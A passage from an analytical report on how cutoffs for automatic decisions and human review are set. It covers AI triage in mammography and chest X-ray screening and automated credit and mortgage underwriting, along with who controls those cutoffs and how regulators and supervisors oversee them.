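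Adding a small number of clear cases is easier to justify. Adding 200 randomly chosen cleared cases would increase the work by 11% and include about four positives. If reviewers can't tell which cases the system deferred, the organisation can also test directly whether the deferral message changes their decisions, by attaching it to a random half of the deferred cases and comparing the two halves.

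The organisation also has to measure reviewers on the band itself. Konuk and colleagues propose a joint risk-coverage curve, which adds the reviewers' errors to the machine's:

joint risk = (machine errors + reviewer errors) / all cases

With 164 automatic errors, the joint risk is 3.4% if reviewers decide about 90% of the deferred cases correctly, and 5.2% if they decide only about 80% correctly. The ordinary risk-coverage curve would be identical for both groups of reviewers because it leaves out what happens after deferral.

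Joint risk still counts misses and false alarms equally, so the organisation also needs the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, preferably for separate parts of the band. The cost formula for imperfect reviewers requires both figures. To measure them, someone must establish the correct answers independently, because a reviewer's decision can't be checked against itself.

Measuring how well an individual reviewer decides takes many cases. A reviewer who decides 200 cases from the example band will see about 77 positives. If the reviewer recognises 90% of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 7 percentage points either way. Pooling results across reviewers gives a usable average much sooner, but it can hide large differences like those among the radiologists looking for blood clots.

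## How radiology sets its cutoffs, and who decides

Most European breast screening programmes, including the UK's, have two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, another reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading but takes twice the work. Vara, a German company that sells AI for screening, says about 97% of the mammograms are normal. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each exam.

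A screening programme can use AI at several points in this process. It can use the AI's score to choose how many radiologists read each exam, with at least one reading every exam. It can automatically clear the exams with the lowest scores, and perhaps also recall the women with the highest scores, so that radiologists read only the remaining exams, the deferral band. Or it can replace one of the two readers with AI. The cutoff then determines which AI scores count as a recall, and people settle any disagreement between the AI and the remaining radiologist.

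### Where the cutoffs come from

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies covering a total of 1.03 million screening exams and lists how each study chose its cutoffs. Most of the studies were simulations on past exams.

| Source of the cutoff | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default | 3 | Sweden: a score of 10 out of 10 brings in a second reader |
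| Fixed beforehand on development data | 5 | Denmark: clear below 5, recall above 9.989 |
| Chosen to meet a workload or detection target | 2 | Sweden: clear about half of the exams |
| Tuned afterwards on the study's own exams | 1 | Turkey: best balance of sensitivity and specificity |
| No cutoff, radiologists just see the score | 2 | Spain and the United States |

None of these methods starts from a stated penalty for missing a cancer. The two studies with explicit targets show how much the choice of target matters. A team in Malmö, Sweden, chose a cutoff of 3 out of 10 in order to clear about half of the exams. Radiologists who double-read the rest found 121 cancers, compared with 127 when they read every exam. A US team instead set its cutoff low enough to keep every cancer that radiologists had found in the validation data. On the study's main set of exams, this cutoff missed only one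 of 173 cancers, but it removed only 19% of the reading.

One of the Danish simulations applied both a lower and an upper cutoff to 114,421 exams. The system cleared 63% of them, recalled the few that scored above 9.989 and left the rest to two radiologists. This arrangement found 779 cancers instead of 791 and cut recalls from 2,898 to 2,357.

Small changes in a cutoff can have large effects when most cancers score near the top of the scale. Another Danish study replaced the second reader with AI on 257,671 exams and tried two cutoffs, 9.57 to match human sensitivity and 9.71 to match human specificity. The higher cutoff led to about 1,700 fewer recalls but about 100 fewer cancers found. A programme that preferred the higher cutoff would be accepting no more than about 16 extra recalls to find one more cancer.

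The Turkish study picked the cutoff with the highest Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on the same exams it used to measure the results, which probably makes the results look too good. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) found the same flaw in two of nine studies of AI reading alone. Three of the nine set the cutoff to match a human reader's specificity, and four used a cutoff from the vendor or the model. On average, the AI found 73% of cancers with a specificity of 92%, but Ciurescu and colleagues warn that this average combines nine studies that each addressed a different question.

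The Dutch study of uncertainty bands described earlier avoided this flaw by testing its thresholds on separate exams. With its method, though, a programme would have to choose how much uncertainty to accept as well as which malignancy score leads to a recall.

### Changing the number of readers

The Swedish randomised trial described earlier is called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It used Transpara, a commercial product that scores exams from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, with the AI's marks visible only for scores of 8 or 9. Two radiologists read exams that scored 10, also with the marks visible. Women in the top 1% of risk were recalled unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm.

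The trial used the vendor's default cutoff, which gave a second reader only to exams with a score of 10. The vendor's scale assigns that score to roughly a tenth of exams, so radiologists do 110 readings for every 100 exams instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The trial measured a 44% reduction, so the decrease came almost entirely from how the vendor had divided its scale.

The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Ciurescu and colleagues report that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's results for interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography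 Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Epocrates reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

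This is the strongest evidence in radiology for using a score to allocate reviewers. It suggests that a second reader adds little on exams with low scores, at least when the AI also marks suspicious areas on the riskier ones. But the trial tested only one set of cutoffs, so it can't show whether starting second reads at a score of 9 would have been better. It also didn't test automatic clearing, because a radiologist read every exam.

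### Normal tags and a safety net

PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, used two cutoffs but left every decision to radiologists. Vara's software tagged exams below the lower cutoff as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist judged an exam above the upper cutoff to be unsuspicious, the software showed a warning, called the "safety net" in the study, with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist could then change the decision or reject the warning.

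In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report that the cutoffs came from past exams representative of German screening. The targets were to tag about 60% of exams as normal and trigger the safety net on 1.5%. In the study, which covered 461,818 women, the software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal and triggered the safety net on 1.5%.

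Radiologists used the AI viewer for 260,739 of these women. They saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 warnings shown. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose warnings they rejected had cancer. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled a slightly smaller share of women when using AI.

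Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer, so these two groups were not randomised. Some radiologists used the viewer for exams tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and their result held up under several other methods, but MASAI remains better evidence that AI caused the improvement.

PRAIM also gives some idea of how many cancers would be missed if nobody read the exams below the lower cutoff. Among exams tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 exams (13 per 100,000) in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 exams (23 per 100,000) in the control group, where they could not see the tag. The difference could be partly due to chance or selection, but radiologists may also look less carefully at an exam tagged as normal. If so, the higher rate is the better estimate of how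 many cancers automatic clearing would miss. Neither rate includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if no one had read the exams tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower. But most of the detection gain came from the upper cutoff, and a programme could get that gain without leaving any exams unread. The calculation is good evidence for using the two cutoffs together, but it doesn't show that the lower one is harmless.

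### Replacing the second reader

The UK's AIMS study (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening) tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports results on past exams from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. Google, the vendor, first chose a cutoff for each centre from 10,000 of that centre's cases, aiming for a suitable recall rate. It followed rules the research team had agreed on beforehand for balancing sensitivity, specificity and the number of arbitrations. Warren and colleagues say that different rules would have produced a different cutoff, and that in live use the centre's staff would agree to the cutoff.

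Ten thousand cases are enough to set a recall rate accurately, but they provide much less information about missed cancers. At the centres' detection rate of 7.6 per 1,000 women, the sample would contain only about 76 cancers found at screening. Staff who agree to a local cutoff would therefore have good evidence about their future workload but only a rough idea of how many cancers the AI will miss.

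In the study, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases. After arbitration, AI with one human reader did about as well as two human readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. The sensitivities look low because the study counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. Screen readings fell by 46%, after accounting for the 8.7% of women whose exams the AI excluded for reasons such as implants.

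The effect on arbitration depended on local practice, with arbitrations rising by 142% at a centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at one that already arbitrates every recall. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Sossavi and colleagues describe an Australian simulation in which arbitrations rose by 305% with one cutoff and 113% with a stricter one. A hospital that judges a cutoff only by the number of readings saved could find that much of the work has moved to its most experienced staff.

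Arbitration also limited how many extra cancers the AI could help find. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the cancers that surfaced later, either between screenings or at the next one. After arbitration, only 31 of these 371 cancers led to a recall, compared with 21 when two people had read the exams. The arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical, since they also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer. For half of the cancers they wrongly dismissed, the AI had marked the right place, though it had often marked other places too. A lower cutoff would flag more early cancers, but it would help only if arbitrators could tell those flags from the false ones.

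### Trading readings for missed cancers

If a system clears low-scoring exams without a radiologist reading them, someone must be able to justify the cutoff. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare possible cutoffs. They used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, to score 114,229 past mammograms from one US institution. Of the women screened, 864 had a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. Radiologists had recalled 716 of them and missed 148.

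Among the cleared exams, Bernstein and colleagues count only the cancers that radiologists had found. They then subtract any extra cancers that radiologists might find in the remaining exams, since they would have fewer exams to read and a larger share of those would contain cancer. The number of additional missed cancers is

E − gH

where E is the number of cancers in cleared exams that radiologists had found, H is the number of cancers in the remaining exams that radiologists had missed, and g is the share of those that they would now find.

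With a cutoff of 0.20 and g = 30%, there would be 141 − 0.30 × 66, or 121, additional missed cancers, and radiologists would read 75% fewer exams. With a cutoff of 0.05, the change would be 30 − 0.30 × 129, or about −9, so there would be no additional missed cancers, and radiologists would read 36% fewer exams. Bernstein and colleagues stress that 30% is hypothetical. The table uses their counts to show how large g would have to be at each cutoff to avoid additional missed cancers.

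| Cutoff | Exams cleared | Cancers cleared that radiologists had found (E) | Missed cancers in remaining exams (H) | Break-even value of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | None |

At a threshold of 0.20, even if radiologists found all 66 of the cancers they had missed, there would still be 75 more missed cancers than before. At 0.05, they would need to find 23% of the cancers they had missed to avoid missing more than before, and it is much less certain whether they could.

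One reason to doubt it is that clearing 36% of exams raises the share with cancer among the rest only from 0.76% to 1.1%. If radiologists' impressions follow two bell curves like those in the earlier example, and they adjust their standard perfectly to the new share, they would find about 30 of the 129 missed cancers, just enough to break even. They would also recall about 2,300 more women without cancer, nearly offsetting the 2,444 false recalls avoided by clearing the other exams. Real radiologists may not adjust perfectly, and some missed cancers leave no visible trace on the mammogram.

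The trials suggest an improvement well below 23%. In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI's marks on the riskier exams, but interval cancers fell by only 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. In AIMS, AI and arbitration led to the recall of only ten more of the 350 later cancers that two human readers had not recalled, or about 3%. Many of those cancers appeared years after the mammogram, so they were probably harder to see than cancers diagnosed within 12 months. If g were 12%, the cutoff of 0.05 would add about 15 missed cancers, and adding none would require a cutoff between 0.03 and 0.04.

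The cutoff of 0.20 came from Youden's index, which gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity. These data contain 131 exams without cancer for each exam with one, so maximising the index implicitly treats a missed cancer as equivalent to reading 131 normal exams. In a population with half as many cancers, it would treat a missed cancer as equivalent to about 260 readings, although the harm to the woman would be the same.

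Bernstein and colleagues don't state how many readings it is worth doing to find one cancer, but choosing between their two cutoffs implies a judgment about it. Moving from 0.05 to 0.20 removes another 44,093 readings and misses another 111 cancers that radiologists had found, or one for every 397 readings removed. A practice that chose 0.20 over 0.05 would be deciding that finding one of these cancers is not worth 397 readings.

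A better model can make the cutoff easier to choose. With a cutoff that clears 70% of exams, Mirai would miss 17% of the cancers that radiologists had found. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation in which a commercial product reduced reading by about the same amount and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The two studies used different populations and kinds of image, but the gap is large enough that a hospital shouldn't copy a cutoff, or an expected reduction in reading, from a study of another product.

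### Reports that no radiologist reads

In September 2026, Vara received a European certificate for software that can report a clearly normal screening mammogram without a radiologist reading it. The company calls this autonomous triage and says no other breast imaging product had been certified to do it. Vara had received a certificate for AI as an independent second reader in October 2025, according to RT Medical, another imaging vendor. The new certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. MedTech Dive reports that at least one radiologist must read every exam the system doesn't classify as normal.

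The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the main study Vara cites, tested a different arrangement, in which radiologists read every exam, including those tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues' calculation of the results if those exams had gone unread is relevant evidence, but they made it afterwards, using decisions by radiologists who knew they were responsible for every exam. MedTech Dive reports that Vara funded the study.

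Vara bases its argument for the certificate partly on a monitoring system that can return a site to full human reading. Its statement does not give a cutoff, an expected share of unread exams or a maximum rate of missed cancers, all of which a programme would need to compare the product with double reading. In a review published the same month, Ciurescu and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist.

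Chest X-rays reached this stage earlier. In 2022, Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a European certificate for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of this kind of automation, in which the share of X-rays cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. Three of the studies show why that share, or any other single number, is a poor guide to safety.

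| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK hospitals | 3,887 | 15.0% | 13 of 3,307 (0.4%) | 2.2% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 0.08% |
| Several sites in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 0.10% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but its false omission rate was about one-twentieth of the UK system's because only 0.3% of the Indian X-rays were abnormal, compared with 85% of the UK hospital ones. A regulator that set only a maximum false omission rate could approve the Indian cutoff and reject the UK one.

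Vasilev and colleagues seem too confident in concluding that these systems are ready for clinical practice. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and five had a high risk of bias. In the largest prospective study, by Vasilev's own team, the system cleared 54.8% of 575,549 Russian X-rays, with 290 misses. The review reports perfect specificity for this study, but only because it counts every X-ray that the system kept for a radiologist as abnormal. That would make 45% of these preventive X-rays abnormal, while the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The studies also defined "abnormal" differently, including from 9 to 75 kinds of finding, and this definition affects which X-rays a system can safely clear as much as the cutoff does.

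The United States is more restrictive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, has a category for triage software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. By definition, this software doesn't remove cases from the reading queue, so a cutoff can move a scan forward but can't leave it unread. The FDA has allowed autonomous diagnosis in another field. The Next Web notes that in 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting the result.

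No such product seems to have reached US breast screening. RT Medical wrote after Vara's certification that no regulator, including the FDA, had authorised anything like it in breast imaging. Bernstein and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that clearing mammograms unread would first require significant changes in policy and regulation. Their comparison of cutoffs can inform US policy, but a US practice can't yet choose a cutoff from the table and stop reading the exams below it.

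### Who controls the cutoff

The vendor usually has the most influence over the cutoff. It designs the scale, recommends the cutoffs and releases new versions of the model. An update can change a cutoff's effect even if nobody changes the cutoff. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of a commercial product gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. After such an update, a programme that assigns a second reader only to exams scored 10 would send more of its cancers to two readers.

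Regulators control what a score is allowed to trigger. In the European Union, a private organisation called a notified body assesses devices such as Vara's, and its certificate determines whether a low score can replace a radiologist or only inform one. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara's monitoring system sets the operating point at each site, so hospitals using the same certified device may have different cutoffs. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight, but for medical devices only from 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web.

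Bernstein and colleagues suggest a more demanding role for regulators, who could require a study in which radiologists read exams with and without AI clearing, use the results to estimate g, and then allow only cutoffs that add no missed cancers. The study would replace the hypothetical 30% with a measurement, but it would be expensive because g probably changes with the cutoff and may differ between groups of radiologists.

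National screening programmes decide whether to use what regulators allow. In Germany's programme, a binding guideline requires two radiologists to read each exam, so a German site can't stop reading normal exams just because Vara has a certificate. Programmes can also decide how many radiologists read the exams that the system doesn't clear, though Vara's certificate requires at least one. If a programme cut the readers for these exams from two to one when it introduced automatic clearing, it would save more work but lose a check on the cases most likely to contain cancer.

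Hospitals and screening centres decide how exams are read and arbitrated once a cutoff is in place. NHS guidance lets each service set its own reading policy, which is why the two AIMS centres had different arbitration rules and such different increases in arbitration. Hospitals and centres can also refuse a proposed cutoff or ask for another, and a method such as SA-ROC would let them test their own limits on local exams. Most of them see too few cancers to check the vendor's choice. A centre can see within weeks that a cutoff creates too much arbitration, but it may take years to see that it misses too many cancers. Local pressure is therefore likely to push cutoffs towards less work unless someone with data from many centres tracks the missed cancers.

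## How lenders set their cutoffs, and who decides

Lenders can put a price on their mistakes more easily than hospitals, because a lender loses money both when a borrower defaults and when it turns away someone who would have repaid. A credit scorecard adds up points for facts about each applicant, such as how long they have had credit, how much they owe compared with their income, and how often they have paid late. Each total corresponds to a chance of default, often written as odds. If 60 borrowers with a certain score repay for every one who defaults, the default rate at that score is 1 in 61, or 1.6%.

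Most credit scores give the safest applicants the highest numbers, the reverse of the scores used so far in this report. The "lower cutoff" still means the one at the lower chance of default, which is the higher number on the scorecard.

MeridianLink, a company that sells lending software, gives an example in which a lender approves applicants in tiers with a "bad rate" under 3.7%, declines those in tiers over 9.6% and refers the rest to underwriters. A bad loan is usually one on which payments are late by a set time, such as 60 days. With these cutoffs, the lender approves 45% of applicants, declines 30% and refers 25%.

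### The break-even default rate

Suppose a lender earns 300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4,000 on a default. If p is the chance of default, the expected profit from approving the loan is

300(1 − p) − 4,000p

This is zero when p = 300/4,300, or about 7.0%, which is the break-even default rate. It equals the earlier no-review cutoff, F/(M + F), with M = 4,000 for a missed default and F = 300 for the profit lost by declining a good borrower. This F leaves out the harm to the applicant. If a wrongful decline cost the applicant another 300 and the lender counted it, the cutoff would rise to 13.0%.

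Near the break-even rate, an automatic decision gains the lender very little. An applicant with a 6% chance of default brings an expected profit of 42, and one with an 8% chance brings an expected loss of 44. A little extra information could reverse either decision, so an underwriter's time is most useful on these cases. At a 1% chance of default, the expected profit is 257, and an underwriter would need much stronger evidence to justify declining the loan.

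The width of the band depends on how well underwriters can predict defaults. Suppose a review costs 30, and underwriters would decline half of the applicants who would default and approve 80% of those who would repay. The formulas for imperfect reviewers then give

lower cutoff = (30 + 0.2 × 300) / (0.5 × 4,000 + 0.2 × 300) = 4.4%

upper cutoff = (0.8 × 300 − 30) / (0.5 × 4,000 + 0.8 × 300) = 9.4%

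This band is close to the one in MeridianLink's example, although that lender's costs may be different. If underwriters could foresee every default, the band would run from 0.75% to 90%, and they would review nearly everyone. They can't, because they have to predict events such as a job loss that may be a year away, whereas a radiologist looks for a cancer that is already there. If underwriters caught only 30% of future defaulters instead of half, there would be no band.

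Unlike hospitals, lenders can also change the price. A lender would expect to lose money on an applicant with an 8% chance of default at a margin of 300, but would break even at a margin of about 348. A lender that charges riskier borrowers more can therefore approve people above its old cutoff without expecting a loss, as long as the higher price doesn't itself cause more defaults.

### Loss targets, approval targets and staff

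Many lenders start from a target loss rate. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities*, which the FDIC, a US bank supervisor, wrote for its examiners in 2007, says that banks control the quality of their lending by setting the cutoff score at the desired loss rate. A target loss rate is a limit on errors, and it has the weakness described earlier, that an average can hide very risky cases.

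A lender should compare the break-even default rate with the default rate of the riskiest group it approves, rather than with the average across all its loans. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the earlier table are loan applicants. Approving those scored 0.01 and 0.05 gives an average default rate of 2.0% and an expected profit of 1.71 million. Adding the 1,000 applicants scored 0.20 raises the average to only 4.0%, still below the break-even rate of 7.0%, but the lender loses an average of 560 on each added loan, so its profit falls by a third, to 1.15 million.

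A lender can also miss its loss target because of the mix of borrowers, even when its scores are accurate. *Credit Scoring Models*, a 1997 bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes this happening with mailed credit offers. People with weaker scores in the approved range accepted more often than the bank expected, and people with stronger scores accepted less often. Losses could then far exceed the projection even though borrowers at each score defaulted about as often as the model predicted.

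Approval targets move the cutoffs the other way. In another MeridianLink example, a lender approves 40% of applicants with a bad rate of 0.5%. With a better scorecard, it could keep approving 40% and cut the bad rate to 0.2%, or keep the bad rate at 0.5% and approve 70%. MeridianLink expects most lenders to choose something in between. Lenders can't make this choice from the data alone, because it depends on how much they want to grow.

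Staff time affects both edges of the band. If a shortage of underwriters raised the effective cost of a review from 30 to 60 in the break-even example, the band would shrink from 4.4–9.4% to 5.8–8.0%. If the cost rose above about 84, no review would be worth doing.

MeridianLink also describes a large car lender whose system decided 11% of applications by itself. With a new scorecard and new rules, the system would decide 66%, approving 40% and declining 26%, and leave the other 34% to underwriters. The company projected that total approvals would rise from 40% to 54% and the bad rate would fall from 1.86% to 1.74%.

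These figures come from a simulation by the company selling the scorecard, and they are probably too optimistic. The company assumed that underwriters would still approve 41% of the applications that reached them. But the system would now approve many of the safest applicants itself, leaving underwriters with a riskier group. Some of the new approvals would also go to people like those the lender used to decline, and the lender never learned whether those people would have repaid.

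### Rules that refer a case whatever its score

Lenders add policy rules that send some applications to a person even if the score is far from either cutoff. Suspected fraud is the clearest case, since a stolen identity may come with an excellent credit history. According to the FDIC's manual, when a US credit report carries a fraud alert, the lender generally has to verify the applicant's identity before opening a new account, however high the score, and can't decline the application just because of the alert.

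Large loans justify more review because errors cost more on larger loans, while a review may cost about the same. If the margin and the loss in the break-even example were both ten times larger, the break-even rate would still be 7.0%, but the band would widen from 4.4–9.4% to 3.1–10.6%. A large loan may also fall outside the range of the data used to build the score. The OCC's bulletin gives the example of a bank that scores applicants for $1 million loans with a model built for business loans under $250,000.

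Thin files show few past accounts, so lenders are missing information about these applicants. MeridianLink found that applicants with fewer than three accounts had higher bad rates than other applicants in the same tier of a general-purpose score, so a rule that refers them to underwriters is useful with that score. The custom scorecard already included similar information, and the difference in risk almost disappeared. With that scorecard, the rule would only have made more work for underwriters.

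Old rules can therefore keep the band wider than the score justifies. The car lender had 19 rules, and MeridianLink proposed keeping seven. Dropping all the rules on credit risk would have raised the share of automatic decisions further, from 66% to 81%. A lender should be slower to drop rules on identity, fraud or legal requirements, because a model that predicts missed payments may not detect those problems.

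### How US mortgage systems refer cases

Most US mortgages go through a programme run or backed by the government. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages, mainly for people with small deposits or lower credit scores. Each has an automated underwriting system, called Desktop Underwriter at Fannie Mae, Loan Product Advisor at Freddie Mac and TOTAL at the FHA. The lender enters the application, and the system estimates the risk of default and checks whether the loan meets the programme's rules, such as the maximum loan size.

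As of August 2026, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lists four findings:

- Approve/Eligible: the risk is acceptable and the loan meets the programme's rules.
- Approve/Ineligible: the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks a rule.
- Refer with Caution: the risk is too high for automated approval.
- Out of Scope: the system can't assess this kind of loan.

The main findings from Freddie Mac's system are "Accept" and "Caution". According to *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, a summary on a home-buying website, an "Accept" relieves the lender of some liability, while a "Caution" requires a full manual review that finds strengths to offset the risks. The FHA's system returns "Accept" or "Refer", and a "Refer" goes to an underwriter.

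None of these systems declines an applicant outright, so each formally has only one cutoff. But a poor finding also restricts what the lender can do with the loan. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2015) says that a loan with this finding can't be delivered to Fannie Mae as a Desktop Underwriter loan if the data were accurate. The lender can correct wrong data and rerun the application, decline it, or see whether the loan qualifies for manual underwriting.

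The manual route is narrower than an ordinary referral band. The 2024 text of Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* allowed it when serious errors in the credit report had led to the finding, or when the borrower's credit problems had extenuating circumstances. The loan type had to allow manual underwriting, the loan had to meet Fannie Mae's standard guidelines, and the lender had to deliver it with a special code. An underwriter's belief that the system was too cautious was not a listed reason.

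A good finding doesn't guarantee a loan either, because an underwriter at the lender makes the final decision. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared these decisions with the systems' findings for nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The systems withheld full acceptance from 6% of applications, lenders denied 10%, and the finding and the decision differed on 9%.

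These rounded figures imply that lenders denied about 6.5% of all applications after the system had accepted them, so roughly two-thirds of denials followed an acceptance. They also imply that lenders approved about 40% of the applications the system had not accepted, or about 2.5% of all applications.

Some of these disagreements arise for reasons other than the underwriter's judgment of the borrower. Bhutta and colleagues explain that a lender may be unable to verify an applicant's income after the system has accepted it, or the home may turn out to be worth less than expected. Many lenders also apply "overlays", standards stricter than the programme's own. Underwriters can also be more lenient than the system, for example by forgiving a past missed payment that the applicant can explain.

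### Who sets each cutoff

For government-backed mortgages, the agencies set the first cutoff because they carry most of the credit risk. Lenders then add their overlays, partly because an agency may force them to take back a faulty loan. An applicant therefore faces the stricter of the two cutoffs, which can differ between lenders that use the same automated system.

When a bank keeps its loans, its own managers choose the cutoffs, often through a credit committee. The FDIC's manual tells examiners to check that lending standards fit the risk limits set by the bank's board, and to read the relevant board and committee minutes. It also warns that a bank can take on more risk without changing the minimum score, for example by raising credit limits or sending more offers to people with lower scores.

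A vendor can have a lot of influence without formally making any decision. MeridianLink's consultants built the car lender's scorecard, simulated the cutoffs and proposed which rules to drop. Another vendor, Credit2B, gives suppliers a score and a recommended credit line for each business customer. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) report in *Machine + Man* that some suppliers required staff to follow the recommendation, while others allowed limited changes or changes that a senior manager had approved. Where staff had to follow it, the vendor's model in effect set the amount of credit.

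A business partner can also influence the cutoffs. The FDIC's manual discusses retailers that offer store cards through a bank and want as many customers as possible to have one. A loss-sharing agreement gives the retailer a reason to accept stricter standards, but it also changes the bank's calculation. If the retailer covered a quarter of each loss in the earlier example, the bank would lose 3,000 on a default instead of 4,000, and its break-even rate would rise from 7.0% to 9.1%.

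A fintech company that finds borrowers for a bank may want more approvals, especially if it earns a fee on each loan and bears none of the losses. The bank can protect itself by keeping control of the cutoffs in the contract, or by making the fintech company bear enough of the losses to want cutoffs similar to the bank's.

### What supervisors ask

Supervisors have paid most attention to overrides, which are decisions that go against the score. The OCC's 1997 bulletin divides them into policy overrides, which follow a special rule, informational overrides, which use facts that the model lacks, and intuitive overrides, which rest on a gut feeling. It told banks to set a maximum override rate, record the reason for each override and track how the loans performed. It also gave two definitions:

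high-side override rate = declines above the cutoff score / all applicants above it

low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff score / all applicants below it

A referral band makes override rates ambiguous. The bulletin describes banks that referred applicants scoring between 190 and 210 to an analyst and left those decisions out of their override rates. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using 210 as the cutoff, so that approving someone who scored 200 would count as a low-side override.

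The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose a lender with 10,000 applicants refers 2,500 and automatically declines 3,000, as in MeridianLink's first example. Underwriters then approve 1,000 of the referred applicants and 30 of the declined ones. If the lender leaves out the referred applicants, its low-side override rate is 30 out of 3,000, or 1%. The OCC's method includes them, which makes the rate 1,030 out of 5,500, or 19%.

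The OCC's method shows how much lending depends on people and stops a bank from hiding weak decisions by widening the band. But it treats an analyst who was asked to decide a case as if they had overruled the system. A bank could avoid this by reporting decisions inside and outside the band separately, with default rates for each.

The bulletin also warned that a model can keep ranking applicants correctly while the default risk at a given score changes. In its example, the odds at a score of 200 fall from 60 good accounts for each bad one to 30. The default rate at that score roughly doubles, from 1.6% to 3.2%, so a bank that leaves its cutoff at 200 approves riskier borrowers than it intended.

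None of this specific advice is still in force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the bulletin on April 17, 2026, along with more general guidance from 2011. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly issued a set of principles as a replacement. Under these principles, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should test models before use, compare predictions with outcomes, monitor performance and have independent experts challenge the results. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

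The new guidance doesn't mention overrides or cutoff bands. Its definition of a model also excludes deterministic rules, so a rule that refers every thin file may fall outside the guidance even when the score used alongside it is covered. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. To check whether its referral band works, a bank now has to choose its own measures.

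### Whether underwriters improve on the score

The strongest evidence for a narrow band comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which randomly sent half of its applications to an automated system and half to human underwriters. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. Compared with the underwriters' loans, the automated system's loans had 10.2% higher profit, interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, and a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower.

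The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. This pattern contradicts the usual argument for a band, which is that people can handle the cases that are difficult for a machine. A lender with similar underwriters would gain little by referring its hardest cases to them.

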